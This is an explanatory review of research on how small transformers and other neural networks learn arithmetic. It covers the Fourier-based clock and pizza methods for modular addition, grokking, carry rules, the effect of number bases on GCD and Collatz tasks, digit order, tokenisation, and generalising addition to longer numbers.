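| k = 3 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, 5 scores highest, but 4 and 6 are only 0.19 behind. Adding k = 3 raises the lead to 1.5, because the two waves have the same value only at the right answer and at its opposite, 0, where both are lowest. For p = 113, the lead with k = 1 alone would be less than 0.002. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

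The evidence comes from fitting and ablation. A weighted sum of the five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Combinations of MLP neurons matched the cosine and sine of the added angles, with over 90% of the variation explained in each case. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse, while keeping only those five cut its loss by 70%. The method therefore counts as an algorithm for all sums mod 113.

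Components that rise and fall with a number in this way are Fourier features, and large language models also have circular codes for numbers.

### Watching the method form

Knowing the finished method, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and look for its first traces. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the accuracy on unseen sums still looks flat:

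- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits. It shows how well the general method works by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are missing. It shows how well the network does by memory. A memorised table spreads over many frequencies, so losing five should barely affect it.

Training then splits into three phases:

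| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The general method therefore forms over thousands of epochs while the network still fails on unseen sums. Accuracy on those sums jumps suddenly later, when weight decay removes the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues argue that weight decay favours the general method because it solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised table.

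According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the main limitation of such measures is that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could not have computed restricted loss before they knew the five frequencies, and they say they cannot predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes a more predictive theory, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. This theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised loses that ability.

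Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). The network in Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause of generalisation.

### Averaging points: the pizza method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the angle-adding method the "clock" and described a second method. They trained two nearly identical one-layer transformers on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention can add information from the two numbers but can't multiply one by the other, and the clock method needs such products, for example cos A × cos B. Both networks learned the task.

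The network with constant attention also places the numbers on circles, but takes the midpoint of the two points. In the mod 10 example, 7 and 8 sit at 252° and 288°, so their midpoint is at 270°, 0.95 of the way from the centre to the edge. The sum 1 + 4 has the same answer, 5, and its midpoint is at 90°, 0.59 of the way out. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, on the same line through it. Every answer has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like pizza slices.

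To find the answer, the network doubles the midpoint's angle. Twice 270° is 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, and twice 90° is also 180°, the position of 5. An MLP layer can do this doubling approximately with absolute values. The score of answer c for one frequency is then:

```
|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)
```

The second factor is the clock score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, with k = 1, the midpoints for 2 + 7 = 9 and 3 + 8 = 1 (mod 10) are both at the centre, even though the answers differ. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers still give a very weak signal.

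Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The three main circles in this network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the first factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but it is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so those two circles can help determine the sum when the other can't. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right. It got 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six it had learned. The ordinary network got 100% with three.

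On each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Further experiments varied the attention gradually between constant and ordinary. The networks switched sharply from pizza to clock at a certain attention strength, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

Not every network fits either description. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy met a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6–12% of the deeper ones. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

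### How an MLP layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every input to check that it doubles the angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the layer does this in pizza networks. It approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, which is called numerical integration.

The neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each neuron has a main frequency k and its own angle φ. Apart from the midpoint's distance from the centre, its activation is ReLU(cos(πk(a + b)/p + φ)). It then changes the logit of answer c in proportion to cos(2πkc/p + 2φ). With infinitely many neurons, and their angles spread evenly round the circle, the total would be:

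```
∫ ReLU(cos(πk(a + b)/p + φ)) × cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)
```

where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the clock score again, up to a constant. A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each contributes one rectangle to the approximation.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, each neuron's output angle was almost exactly twice its input angle, as the formula requires, and the angles were spread roughly evenly. The sum over neurons differed from the integral it approximates by only 3–5%, depending on the frequency. They also used the weights to derive guaranteed limits on the error without running the network on every addition problem. These limits were much looser, at 48–70%. They attribute the looseness to gaps in their understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel.

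They trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Among those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies the networks used. The explanation thus holds for most of these networks.

The complete logits of the closely studied network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, although its attention was constant, as in the pizza method. This happened because most neurons also had a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency. The second wave adds most to the right answer's logit when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza method is weakest, so a pizza network can produce clock-like logits.

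### Two more general accounts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, see the clock method as one case of a method for any finite group. A group is a set of things that we can combine in pairs and undo, such as numbers under modular addition, or the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network does the following:

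1. It turns a and b into matrices.
2. It multiplies the matrices.
3. It scores each answer c by combining the product with the matrix that undoes c, then adding up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest when c is right, because c then exactly undoes the combination of a and b.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the sum of the diagonal entries is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Each frequency k corresponds to a different choice of rotation matrices.

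The main evidence comes from a network trained on rearrangements of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the expected matrices from its activations almost exactly, and removing the more important set of matrices ruined its performance. They then tested two types of network on seven mathematical groups, with four random starting points each. All the networks fitted the general method, but which matrices they used, and how many, varied between runs, even with the same training data.

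In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues cite later work that found a different mechanism for rearrangements, based on subsets called cosets. For modular addition, a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder. McCracken and colleagues propose that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

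This theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, the sum 7 + 8 is odd and divisible by 5, and 5 is the only number from 0 to 9 with both properties, so the sum is 5 modulo 10. More generally, if a modulus is a product of factors that have no divisor in common except 1, the remainders for those factors determine the answer.

A prime modulus has no such factors, but a wave can still approximate a remainder. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so it gives the same value to 0, 6, 12 and so on. With modulus 67, it repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so 0, 6 and 12 get nearly the same value, and the differences grow as the numbers get farther apart. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers with nearly equal values like this an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and the correct answer gets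 the highest total when the network adds the scores from several frequencies.

They prove that if the network's neurons behave as simple waves, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 59, by their formula, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give the right answer a lead of 10% of the maximum score with 90% probability. For a modulus a thousand times larger, 11 are enough.

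McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, on many moduli. The number of frequencies did grow logarithmically with the modulus, except in one-layer networks without trained embeddings, which used about half as many frequencies as the modulus. Replacing the neurons' values with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training settings. With modulus 66, the networks were also more likely to use frequencies that give exact remainders, though they often combined just one of these with others that don't. The researchers had initially expected the exact theorem to apply, and this mixture led them to the approximate version.

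### Do these descriptions conflict?

Most of these accounts describe different levels of the same computation. Numerical integration explains how one layer doubles an angle, which is a step in the pizza method. The matrix account identifies the quantities that a network combines. The remainder account explains why a few frequencies are enough, but not how the network combines a and b. The clock and pizza methods combine them differently, so both can fit the remainder account.

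Researchers dispute whether the clock method ever occurs as Zhong and colleagues describe it, with the angles already added when information leaves the attention layer. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in one of Zhong and colleagues' published clock networks and found the midpoints of the pizza method. They also measured how neurons respond to the two numbers across 703 trained networks, and found that networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable on this measure. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

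This weakens the claim that attention alone adds the angles. It is consistent with the work of Nanda and colleagues, who found the added angles in the output of the MLP layer but did not explain how the layer produced them. The original tests still separate the two designs. Changing the embeddings of a and b affected the logits almost identically in the pizza network (99% similarity) but not in the clock network (33%). So the networks differ in some way, but whether they run two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms.

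### Can a different architecture remove the memorising phase?

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) eliminated grokking on algorithmic tasks and attributed the delay in generalization to the overall size of a network's weights. In 2026, researchers tried to do the same by changing the network's design.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, varied where a one-layer transformer applies layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. The network generalised fastest when the input to the MLP layer was normalised. Their tests suggest this is because the network otherwise relied on the size of the activations to memorise training sums. A network that normalised only the inputs that determine where attention goes did not generalise within 10,000 epochs. The position of the normalisation changed how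 fast the network generalised, but the four main designs they compared all ended up with periodic embeddings.

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, went further and fixed the length of every vector in the residual stream, so that only its direction could carry information. The final layer had a similar constraint. On addition mod 113, with 30% of the sums for training, the average number of epochs before ten networks of each kind generalised was:

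| Learning rate | Ordinary network | Fixed length, with weight decay | Fixed length, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54,160 | 2,400 | 2,480 |
| 0.0006 | 7,800 | 1,560 | 820 |

Yildirim reports that accuracy on training and unseen sums rose together in the fixed-length networks, with no separate memorising phase. Successful networks kept over 99% accuracy with only their five strongest frequencies, so they seem to have found the usual kind of solution sooner. The speed-up was similar for modular multiplication, from 28,220 epochs to 2,200.

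Making attention constant also removed the delay in all ten ordinary networks that Yildirim tested. This seems to conflict with Yildirim's description of the pizza method as relying heavily on memorisation, because Zhong and colleagues found that method in networks with constant attention.

The fixed-length design does not help on every task. On rearrangements of five objects, 8 of 10 ordinary networks generalised, but none of the fixed-length networks did within 100,000 epochs, although they memorised the training data perfectly. Yildirim's explanation is that fixed lengths suit circular solutions, while rearrangements need a different structure.

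Design may not be the main influence on the delay either. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared several types of network on addition mod 97 with carefully matched training, and concluded that the delay depends mainly on how stable the training is and how it interacts with regularisation. Yildirim's figures give this some support, because raising the learning rate sixfold cut the ordinary network's delay by a factor of seven. But at the higher rate, the fixed-length network without weight decay was still more than nine times faster.

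*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) offers a way to connect these results by relating the length of the delay to the difference in weight size between the memorising solution and the general one. Grokking did not occur on a parity task where the memorising solution had the smaller weights. Yildirim argues that fixing the vectors' length prevents the network from memorising with large weights, which would leave little for weight decay to remove.

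## How do the number base, the carry rule and the written format affect learning?

Long addition needs a carry rule as well as modular addition in each column. Schools teach only one rule, carrying a 1, but Dawes and colleagues show that other rules also give a consistent way to add. They trained networks on these rules to see which are easiest to learn.

### Other ways to carry

In base 3, the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and adding 0 never produces a carry. That leaves three pairs of digits. For two-digit numbers, there are three valid rules for what they carry:

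| Digits | Digit written | Carry, ordinary rule | Carry, rule that carries 2 | Carry, mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 + 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rule that carries 2 works because its numerals stand for different numbers. This is how it counts from zero to eight:

```
ordinary rule:        00  01  02  10  11  12  20  21  22
rule that carries 2:  00  02  01  20  22  21  10  12  11
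```

The symbols 1 and 2 are swapped, so 21 stands for five and 01 for two. To add 21 and 01, we start on the right, where we add 1 + 1, write 2 and carry 2. The left column is then 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which leaves 1 after division by 3. The answer is 12, which stands for seven.

Dawes and colleagues call this a single-value rule, because it carries either nothing or one fixed amount. That amount can be any digit that shares no divisor with the base except 1. Base 10 therefore has four such rules, which carry 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each is ordinary addition with the digits renamed.

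The mixed rule in the table carries 1 or 2, depending on the digits. If we read the symbol 2 as −1, the mixed rule is the carry rule for balanced ternary, which uses the digits −1, 0 and 1. For example, 1 + 1 = 3 − 1, so we write −1 and carry 1.

For two-digit numbers in base b, there are b^(b−2) equivalent carry rules, which is 3 in base 3, 16 in base 4, 125 in base 5 and 100 million in base 10. The count comes from shifting the left digit of ordinary two-digit numerals by an amount that depends on the right digit. A right digit of 0 causes no shift, and each of the other b − 1 digits can cause any of b shifts, which gives b^(b−1) systems. Each carry rule belongs to b of these systems, so dividing by b gives b^(b−2) different rules.

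Many carry rules stop working on longer numbers. Dawes and colleagues give an example in base 4 where 001 + 002 + 003 comes to 322 if we add the first two numbers first, but 022 if we start with the last two.

### Three measures of a carry rule

Dawes and colleagues measured each rule in three ways:

- **Boundary dimension** describes how jagged the border is between sums with different carries. Imagine a square table with one number along each side, where each cell's colour shows the carry out of the leftmost column. For the ordinary rule, a straight diagonal separates the two colours. The dimension is the logarithm of the number of border cells divided by the logarithm of the table's width. For two-digit numbers in base 3, the table is 9 cells wide and has 8 border cells, so the estimate is log 8 / log 9 = 0.95. It approaches 1, the dimension of a line, as the numbers get longer.
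- **Carry frequency** is the share of cases in which the rule carries something other than 0.
- **Associativity** is the share of random triples of numbers for which (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z).

Single-value rules have a boundary dimension of 1 and are always associative. A few mixed rules, with dimensions between 1.25 and 1.5, carry less often than the single-value rules and were associative at every length tested, up to five digits. Dawes and colleagues leave open which of these are associative at every length, though the base-3 rule is, since balanced ternary is. The remaining mixed rules have more complicated boundaries and carry more often, and their sums can depend on how the additions are grouped.

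### Which rules networks learned

Dawes and colleagues trained small networks from ten random starting points for each of the 144 rules in bases 3, 4 and 5. They trained the networks on all the sums of two three-digit numbers, then tested them on six-digit sums.

These were recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Here the list had only as many entries as the base, which was between three and five.

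The input format also helped the networks. It presented the digits in pairs from the right, with a gap for the answer digit after each pair. For 342 + 413 in base 5, the network would read 2 and 3, give a digit, read 4 and 1, give a digit, and so on. Because the format lines up the places and puts them in the right order, the network only has to learn to add two digits and remember one carry. A transformer that reads "342 + 413 =" has to match up the digits itself, using signals that mark each token's position.

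With this help, networks trained on single-value rules were almost perfect on six-digit sums and still highly accurate at ten digits. The simpler mixed rules also did much better than the remaining ones, and the gaps between the groups widened as the numbers got longer. Across all 144 rules, the best accuracy on six-digit sums correlated with each measure as follows (1 or −1 would be a perfect match in rank order):

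| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Boundary dimension | −0.87 |
| Carry frequency | −0.66 |
| Associativity | 0.89 |

These figures mostly reflect the differences between the groups. Within the two groups that networks learned well, accuracy was higher for rules that carried more often, the opposite of the overall trend. Also, a rule that isn't associative for three-digit numbers doesn't really define addition for them. The low scores therefore show that networks had trouble with irregular functions, a weaker finding than trouble with unfamiliar ways of adding.

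The way digits were represented also affected learning. At first, each digit had its own code, with no similarity between neighbours such as 1 and 2. With these codes, all the single-value rules are the same task with different symbols, so none is easier for the network to learn. Dawes and colleagues then gave neighbouring digits similar codes. In base 5, the digit 1 became (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05), with the largest entry for 1 itself and the next largest for 0 and 2.

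With the digits in their usual order, networks learned the rules that carry 1 or 4 faster than the rules that carry 2 or 3. With codes based on the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, the result reversed. Dawes and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain why people carry 1. That is a guess about human history based on very small networks, but the experiment shows that the way digits are represented in the input can make one of two equally simple rules easier for a network to learn.

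Accuracy on long numbers also rose from base 3 to base 5. Dawes and colleagues point out that the number of digit pairs grows with the square of the base, from 9 to 25, while the number of three-digit training sums grows with its sixth power, from 729 to 15,625. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base. Every network made 2,500 passes through its training sums, so the base-5 networks had about 21 times as much training, and they also had a bigger memory.

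### Common divisors and the base

Transformers provide clearer evidence that the base matters. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. The inputs were random pairs up to a million, in various bases. Charton measured accuracy on new random pairs, and also counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 each network could identify:

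| Base | Prime factors of the base | Accuracy on random pairs | Divisors identified, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |

The two scores differ so much because small divisors are common. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1, so a network that always outputs 1 is right about 61% of the time. The networks for bases 11 and 31 do hardly any better.

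Charton could predict nearly every answer the networks gave for a greatest common divisor, right or wrong, from the base the numbers were written in. The networks first learned divisors made up of the base's prime factors. They then answered with the largest divisor they had learned that divided both inputs. For 30 and 45, whose greatest common divisor is 15, a base-10 network would answer 5, a base-2 network would answer 1, and a base-30 network would answer 15.

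The number base determines which divisibility tests need only the last digits. In base 10, a number is divisible by 5 if it ends in 0 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits in base 10, but a network that uses base 30 can check it from the last digit alone.

Charton describes the method as a sieve that sorts pairs by one divisor after another. It is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, the standard exact method, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller one. Making the network bigger barely helped. In base 30, a network with under 300,000 parameters reached 93.3%, and one with 714 million reached 93.4%.

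Changing the training data helped far more. Random numbers up to a million mostly have six digits, so the training data contained very few small numbers. When Charton made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, the base-10 network identified 48 divisors instead of 13, and the base-11 network identified 43 instead of 2. The base therefore affects what a network learns first, but it does not set a fixed limit on what the network can learn.

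### The Collatz sequence

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) uses a task with more steps. In the Collatz sequence, an even number is halved and an odd number n becomes (3n + 1)/2. Given an odd number, the transformer had to predict the result of applying the odd-number rule until the number is even, then halving until it is odd again. Starting from 7, the odd-number rule gives 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives the answer, 13.

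The last binary digits of the starting number determine both step counts. The number of upward steps equals the number of 1s at the right-hand end, so 7, which is 111 in binary, takes three. Charton and Narayanan prove that the digits just before those 1s determine the number of halvings.

One network was trained for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with starting numbers up to a trillion. Bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy. Every even base reached at least 81%, while most odd bases stayed below 72%, with base 11 at 37% and base 3 at 25%. This fits the role of the binary ending, because the last digit in base 32 determines the last five binary digits, while in an odd base all the digits are needed just to tell whether a number is odd.

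In every base, accuracy rose in sudden jumps through the same levels. Half of all odd numbers have exactly one upward step, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on, and the same proportions hold for halvings. A network that is right only when there is one upward step and one halving therefore scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%, and the base-3 network never got past this level. The base-11 network also learned the case of two upward steps and one halving, which added 1/4 × 1/2 = 12.5% and brought its accuracy to 37.5%. All the networks learned the same cases in the same order, but the base affected how many they learned.

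The errors were just as regular. In over 90% of failures, the network did the right calculation with the wrong number of steps. For example, the base-27 network could handle at most three halvings after a single upward step. From 53, the sequence goes up to 80 and then needs four halvings to reach 5. A network with this limit would stop after three halvings and answer 10.

In about 70% of the failures in odd bases, the answer was exactly the correct one multiplied by a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8. In many even bases, the answers were only close to such a multiple. Correct answers are always odd, so in an even base they end in an odd digit. The networks had learned this and gave a nearby odd number instead of the even number their calculation would produce.

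To test whether the networks first convert their input to binary, Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks on base conversion alone. Only eight reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases such as base 4 to base 2, and most of the others got less than 0.2% right. The odd-base Collatz networks clearly sort numbers by their binary endings, but how they do it is unexplained.

More balanced training data helped with common divisors but not here. When Charton and Narayanan made examples with many upward steps more common in training, accuracy in the odd bases fell to almost zero.

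### Writing the units digit first

A network that writes the units digit first doesn't have to work out the whole carry chain in advance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested how much this helps. They trained transformers with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits, using one token per character.

With 10,000 training examples, the networks that wrote answers in the usual digit order got 87.18% of new sums right, and those that wrote the digits in reverse got 99.97%. The networks using the reversed format went from failing to near-perfect accuracy somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

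The reversed examples also had a marker symbol at each end, which the ordinary ones lacked. Lee and colleagues had found that padding numbers with zeros to a fixed length helped both formats, and that the marker could replace the padding. Some of the gap may therefore come from the marker. However, *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) reports that reversed answers also took fewer examples to learn when all the numbers were padded with zeros, so the order itself seems to matter.

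That paper offers another explanation for why the usual order is hard to learn. During training, the network sees the correct earlier digits of the answer, which give clues about the later ones. When two single digits add up to 10 or more, for example, the units digit of the answer is more likely to be small. A network can rely on such clues instead of learning to add. Training without the correct earlier digits made learning in the usual order more efficient, though still slightly less efficient than learning in reverse order.

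High accuracy in the reversed format doesn't mean that a network treats all the columns alike. Lee and colleagues left the digit 5 out of one position in the training data and then tested sums with a 5 in that position:

| Position without a 5 in training | Usual order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 76.7% | 66% |
| Tens | 78.5% | 94.2% |
| Hundreds | 83.5% | 85.5% |

With nothing left out, the reversed format scored at least 99.9% on such sums. A network that used the same list of digit sums for every column could have applied what it learned about 5 in the other two positions to the missing one. These networks did so only in part, and the reversed format did worst of all when 5 was missing from the units. Leaving out 500 entire numbers, about half of those available, caused no such drop, and the reversed network still got practically all the sums with those numbers right.

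Writing out the working further reduced the number of training examples needed. When the training text included each digit sum and carry, 2,000 examples were enough for perfect accuracy, and a more detailed version needed only 1,000. Each example is much longer, though, so the total amount of text may not be smaller. Lee and colleagues also replaced the digit sums and carries with random values. The networks then needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, so a correct answer after written working does not prove that the network used the working.

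Reversing the digits doesn't help in every setting. When Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add four numbers, the usual order led to faster learning overall. Lee and colleagues mainly studied how few examples are enough, while Zhao and colleagues used a million, so both results can be right. Adding four numbers can also produce carries as large as 3, which makes the task harder in either order. Zhao and colleagues found the same tendency to learn the leading digits first in a network with 100 million parameters and in a pretrained language model with a billion. Intermediate steps that split the numbers into hundreds, tens and units did not produce a clean right-to-left order of learning.

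Lee and colleagues found that training on answers with their digits reversed can lower accuracy in language models that have already seen many ordinary sums, because the reversed format conflicts with what the models have learned.

### Grouping digits into tokens

If a tokeniser groups digits in threes from the right, as the commas do in 1,246,912, each token is effectively one digit in base 1000. Long carry chains are then rarer, because there are fewer columns and two random three-digit groups sum to 999 only once in a thousand cases. But each column has two million possible cases (1,000 × 1,000 pairs, with or without an incoming carry), compared with 200 in base 10.

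A digit in base 9 represents two base-3 digits, and a digit in base 27 represents three. On the Collatz task, Charton and Narayanan got 25% accuracy in base 3, 83% in base 9 and 71% in base 27. Grouping digits helped a great deal, but larger groups were not always better.

For common divisors, Charton's base-1000 network at first identified 14 divisors and the base-10 network 13. Similar counts are expected, since both bases have only 2 and 5 as prime factors. With more small numbers in the training data, the base-1000 network identified 71 and the base-10 network 48. Neither task is addition, so these results don't show whether three-digit tokens make adding easier.

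Grouping from the left, as GPT-5's tokeniser does, loses the match with place value. Take 600500 + 500400 = 1100900:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 600, 500 | 500, 400 | 1, 100, 900 |
| From the left | 600, 500 | 500, 400 | 110, 090, 0 |

When digits are grouped from the right, the last token of the answer is just 500 + 400, and the other two come from 600 + 500. When they are grouped from the left, the extra digit at the front of the answer moves every boundary by one place, so the middle token, 090, combines digits from both columns of tokens. If the inputs have different lengths, their tokens don't line up either. A network that added the first tokens of 1234567 and 12345, both 123, would produce a misaligned answer.

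## Does addition learned on short numbers extend to longer ones?

Testing a network on sums with more digits than those in its training can show whether it learned the column method, which works at any length, or relies on a memorised table or on position-specific parts like those in Quirke and colleagues' networks. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) treats failure on this test as evidence that a model does not genuinely understand the structure of a task.

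Standard transformers fail to extend addition to longer numbers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that accuracy was no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. Larger models don't seem to do much better. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 15-digit sums and could not add 20-digit numbers.

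### Why standard transformers fail

A transformer needs some signal of the order of its tokens. One common signal is a learned position code, a list of numbers for each position that the network adds to the embedding of the token there. If no training sum is long enough to reach position 60, the code for that position keeps its random starting values, and the network has not learned to use it when a longer sum comes along.

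Untrained position codes are only part of the explanation. Starting each training sum at a random position gives every code some training, but Zhou and colleagues did this and their networks still failed. Cho and colleagues also tried random starting positions, and their results were not consistently better than with no position codes at all.

The other part is matching digits that have the same place value. With one token per digit, the two units digits are four tokens apart in 352 + 448 and six apart in a sum of two five-digit numbers. An attention head that learned to look four tokens back from the second units digit would attend to the plus sign in a sum of two four-digit numbers. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) suspected that this matching is a bigger obstacle than the addition itself.

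A network without position codes can still infer some order if it has more than one layer, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer network without position codes must begin its answers to 12 + 34 and 21 + 43 with the same digit, although the correct answers are 46 and 64. This is because the two questions contain the same tokens and end in the same one. They calculate that such a network can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

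### A programming language for transformers

Transformers can extend what they learn to longer inputs on some tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained one to count from one number to another in runs of up to 50, and it counted almost perfectly in runs of 100. They predicted which tasks would extend this way using RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

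Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can represent the rule for inputs of every length.
- The rule has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them while failing elsewhere.

Counting can be written as a short program, but ordinary addition can't, because finding the matching digits takes arithmetic on their positions. If the answer starts with the leading digit, the program also has to work out the whole carry chain before it writes the first digit.

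Index hints remove the first difficulty by putting a letter before each digit to mark its column, so the network can match digits by their letters. For example, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9, with the units digit of the answer first. With these hints, networks extended what they had learned to longer random sums in either digit order.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains. Networks that wrote the leading digit first failed completely. Most of those that wrote the units first got every sum right once training included sums of more than 40 digits. The difference fits the third condition, since a rule that uses only a few columns to the right answers nearly all random training sums correctly. When the researchers made long and short carry chains equally common in training, networks that wrote the leading digit first also generalized to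 the hard sums.

These experiments support the conjecture, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to predict success and do not say that the trained weights match the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together. Results with index hints vary a lot. McLeish and colleagues describe a later study in which one network added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, while another that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training data scored 0% on 90-digit numbers.

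### Giving every digit its place

The designer can put the column into the position code instead of adding letters to the text. McLeish and colleagues do this with Abacus embeddings, which number the digits within each number. They write every number with the units first, so all units digits get the same code, all tens digits get the next one, and so on. During training, the numbering starts anywhere from 1 to 100, so the network trains on codes up to about 120 even though the training numbers have at most 20 digits.

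Networks with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% of sums right on numbers longer than those in training, up to 100 digits. Reusing the same layers more than once and feeding the original input back in at each layer raised this to 99.1%. McLeish and colleagues point out that the method cannot go beyond the position codes seen in training. That limit comes from the codes, so it would apply even to a network with a perfect rule for adding columns.

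Cho and colleagues' position coupling follows the same idea, with the answer's digits sharing codes with the matching input digits. For 653 + 049, written with the answer reversed as 2070, the codes might be:

| Place | Digits of the two numbers | Answer digit | Shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3, 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Tens | 5, 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 6, 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 5 |

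With this help, one-layer networks trained on up to 10 digits stayed above 95% accuracy up to 70 digits, and those trained on up to 30 digits did so up to 200, the longest length tested. Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer network with two attention heads can add extremely long numbers. By their formula, embeddings of 57 numbers each are enough for more than a million digits.

A network trained on sums of up to five digits had attention patterns close to those in the proof. When the network writes the 7 in the example, one head attends to the hundreds digits, 6 and 0. The other attends to the tens digits, 5 and 4, and to the 0 already written in the tens place. Together, these three digits determine the carry, and some of the hand-built adders on AdderBoard find it the same way. The patterns fit a method that would work at any length, though attention patterns are weaker evidence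 than ablation or patching.

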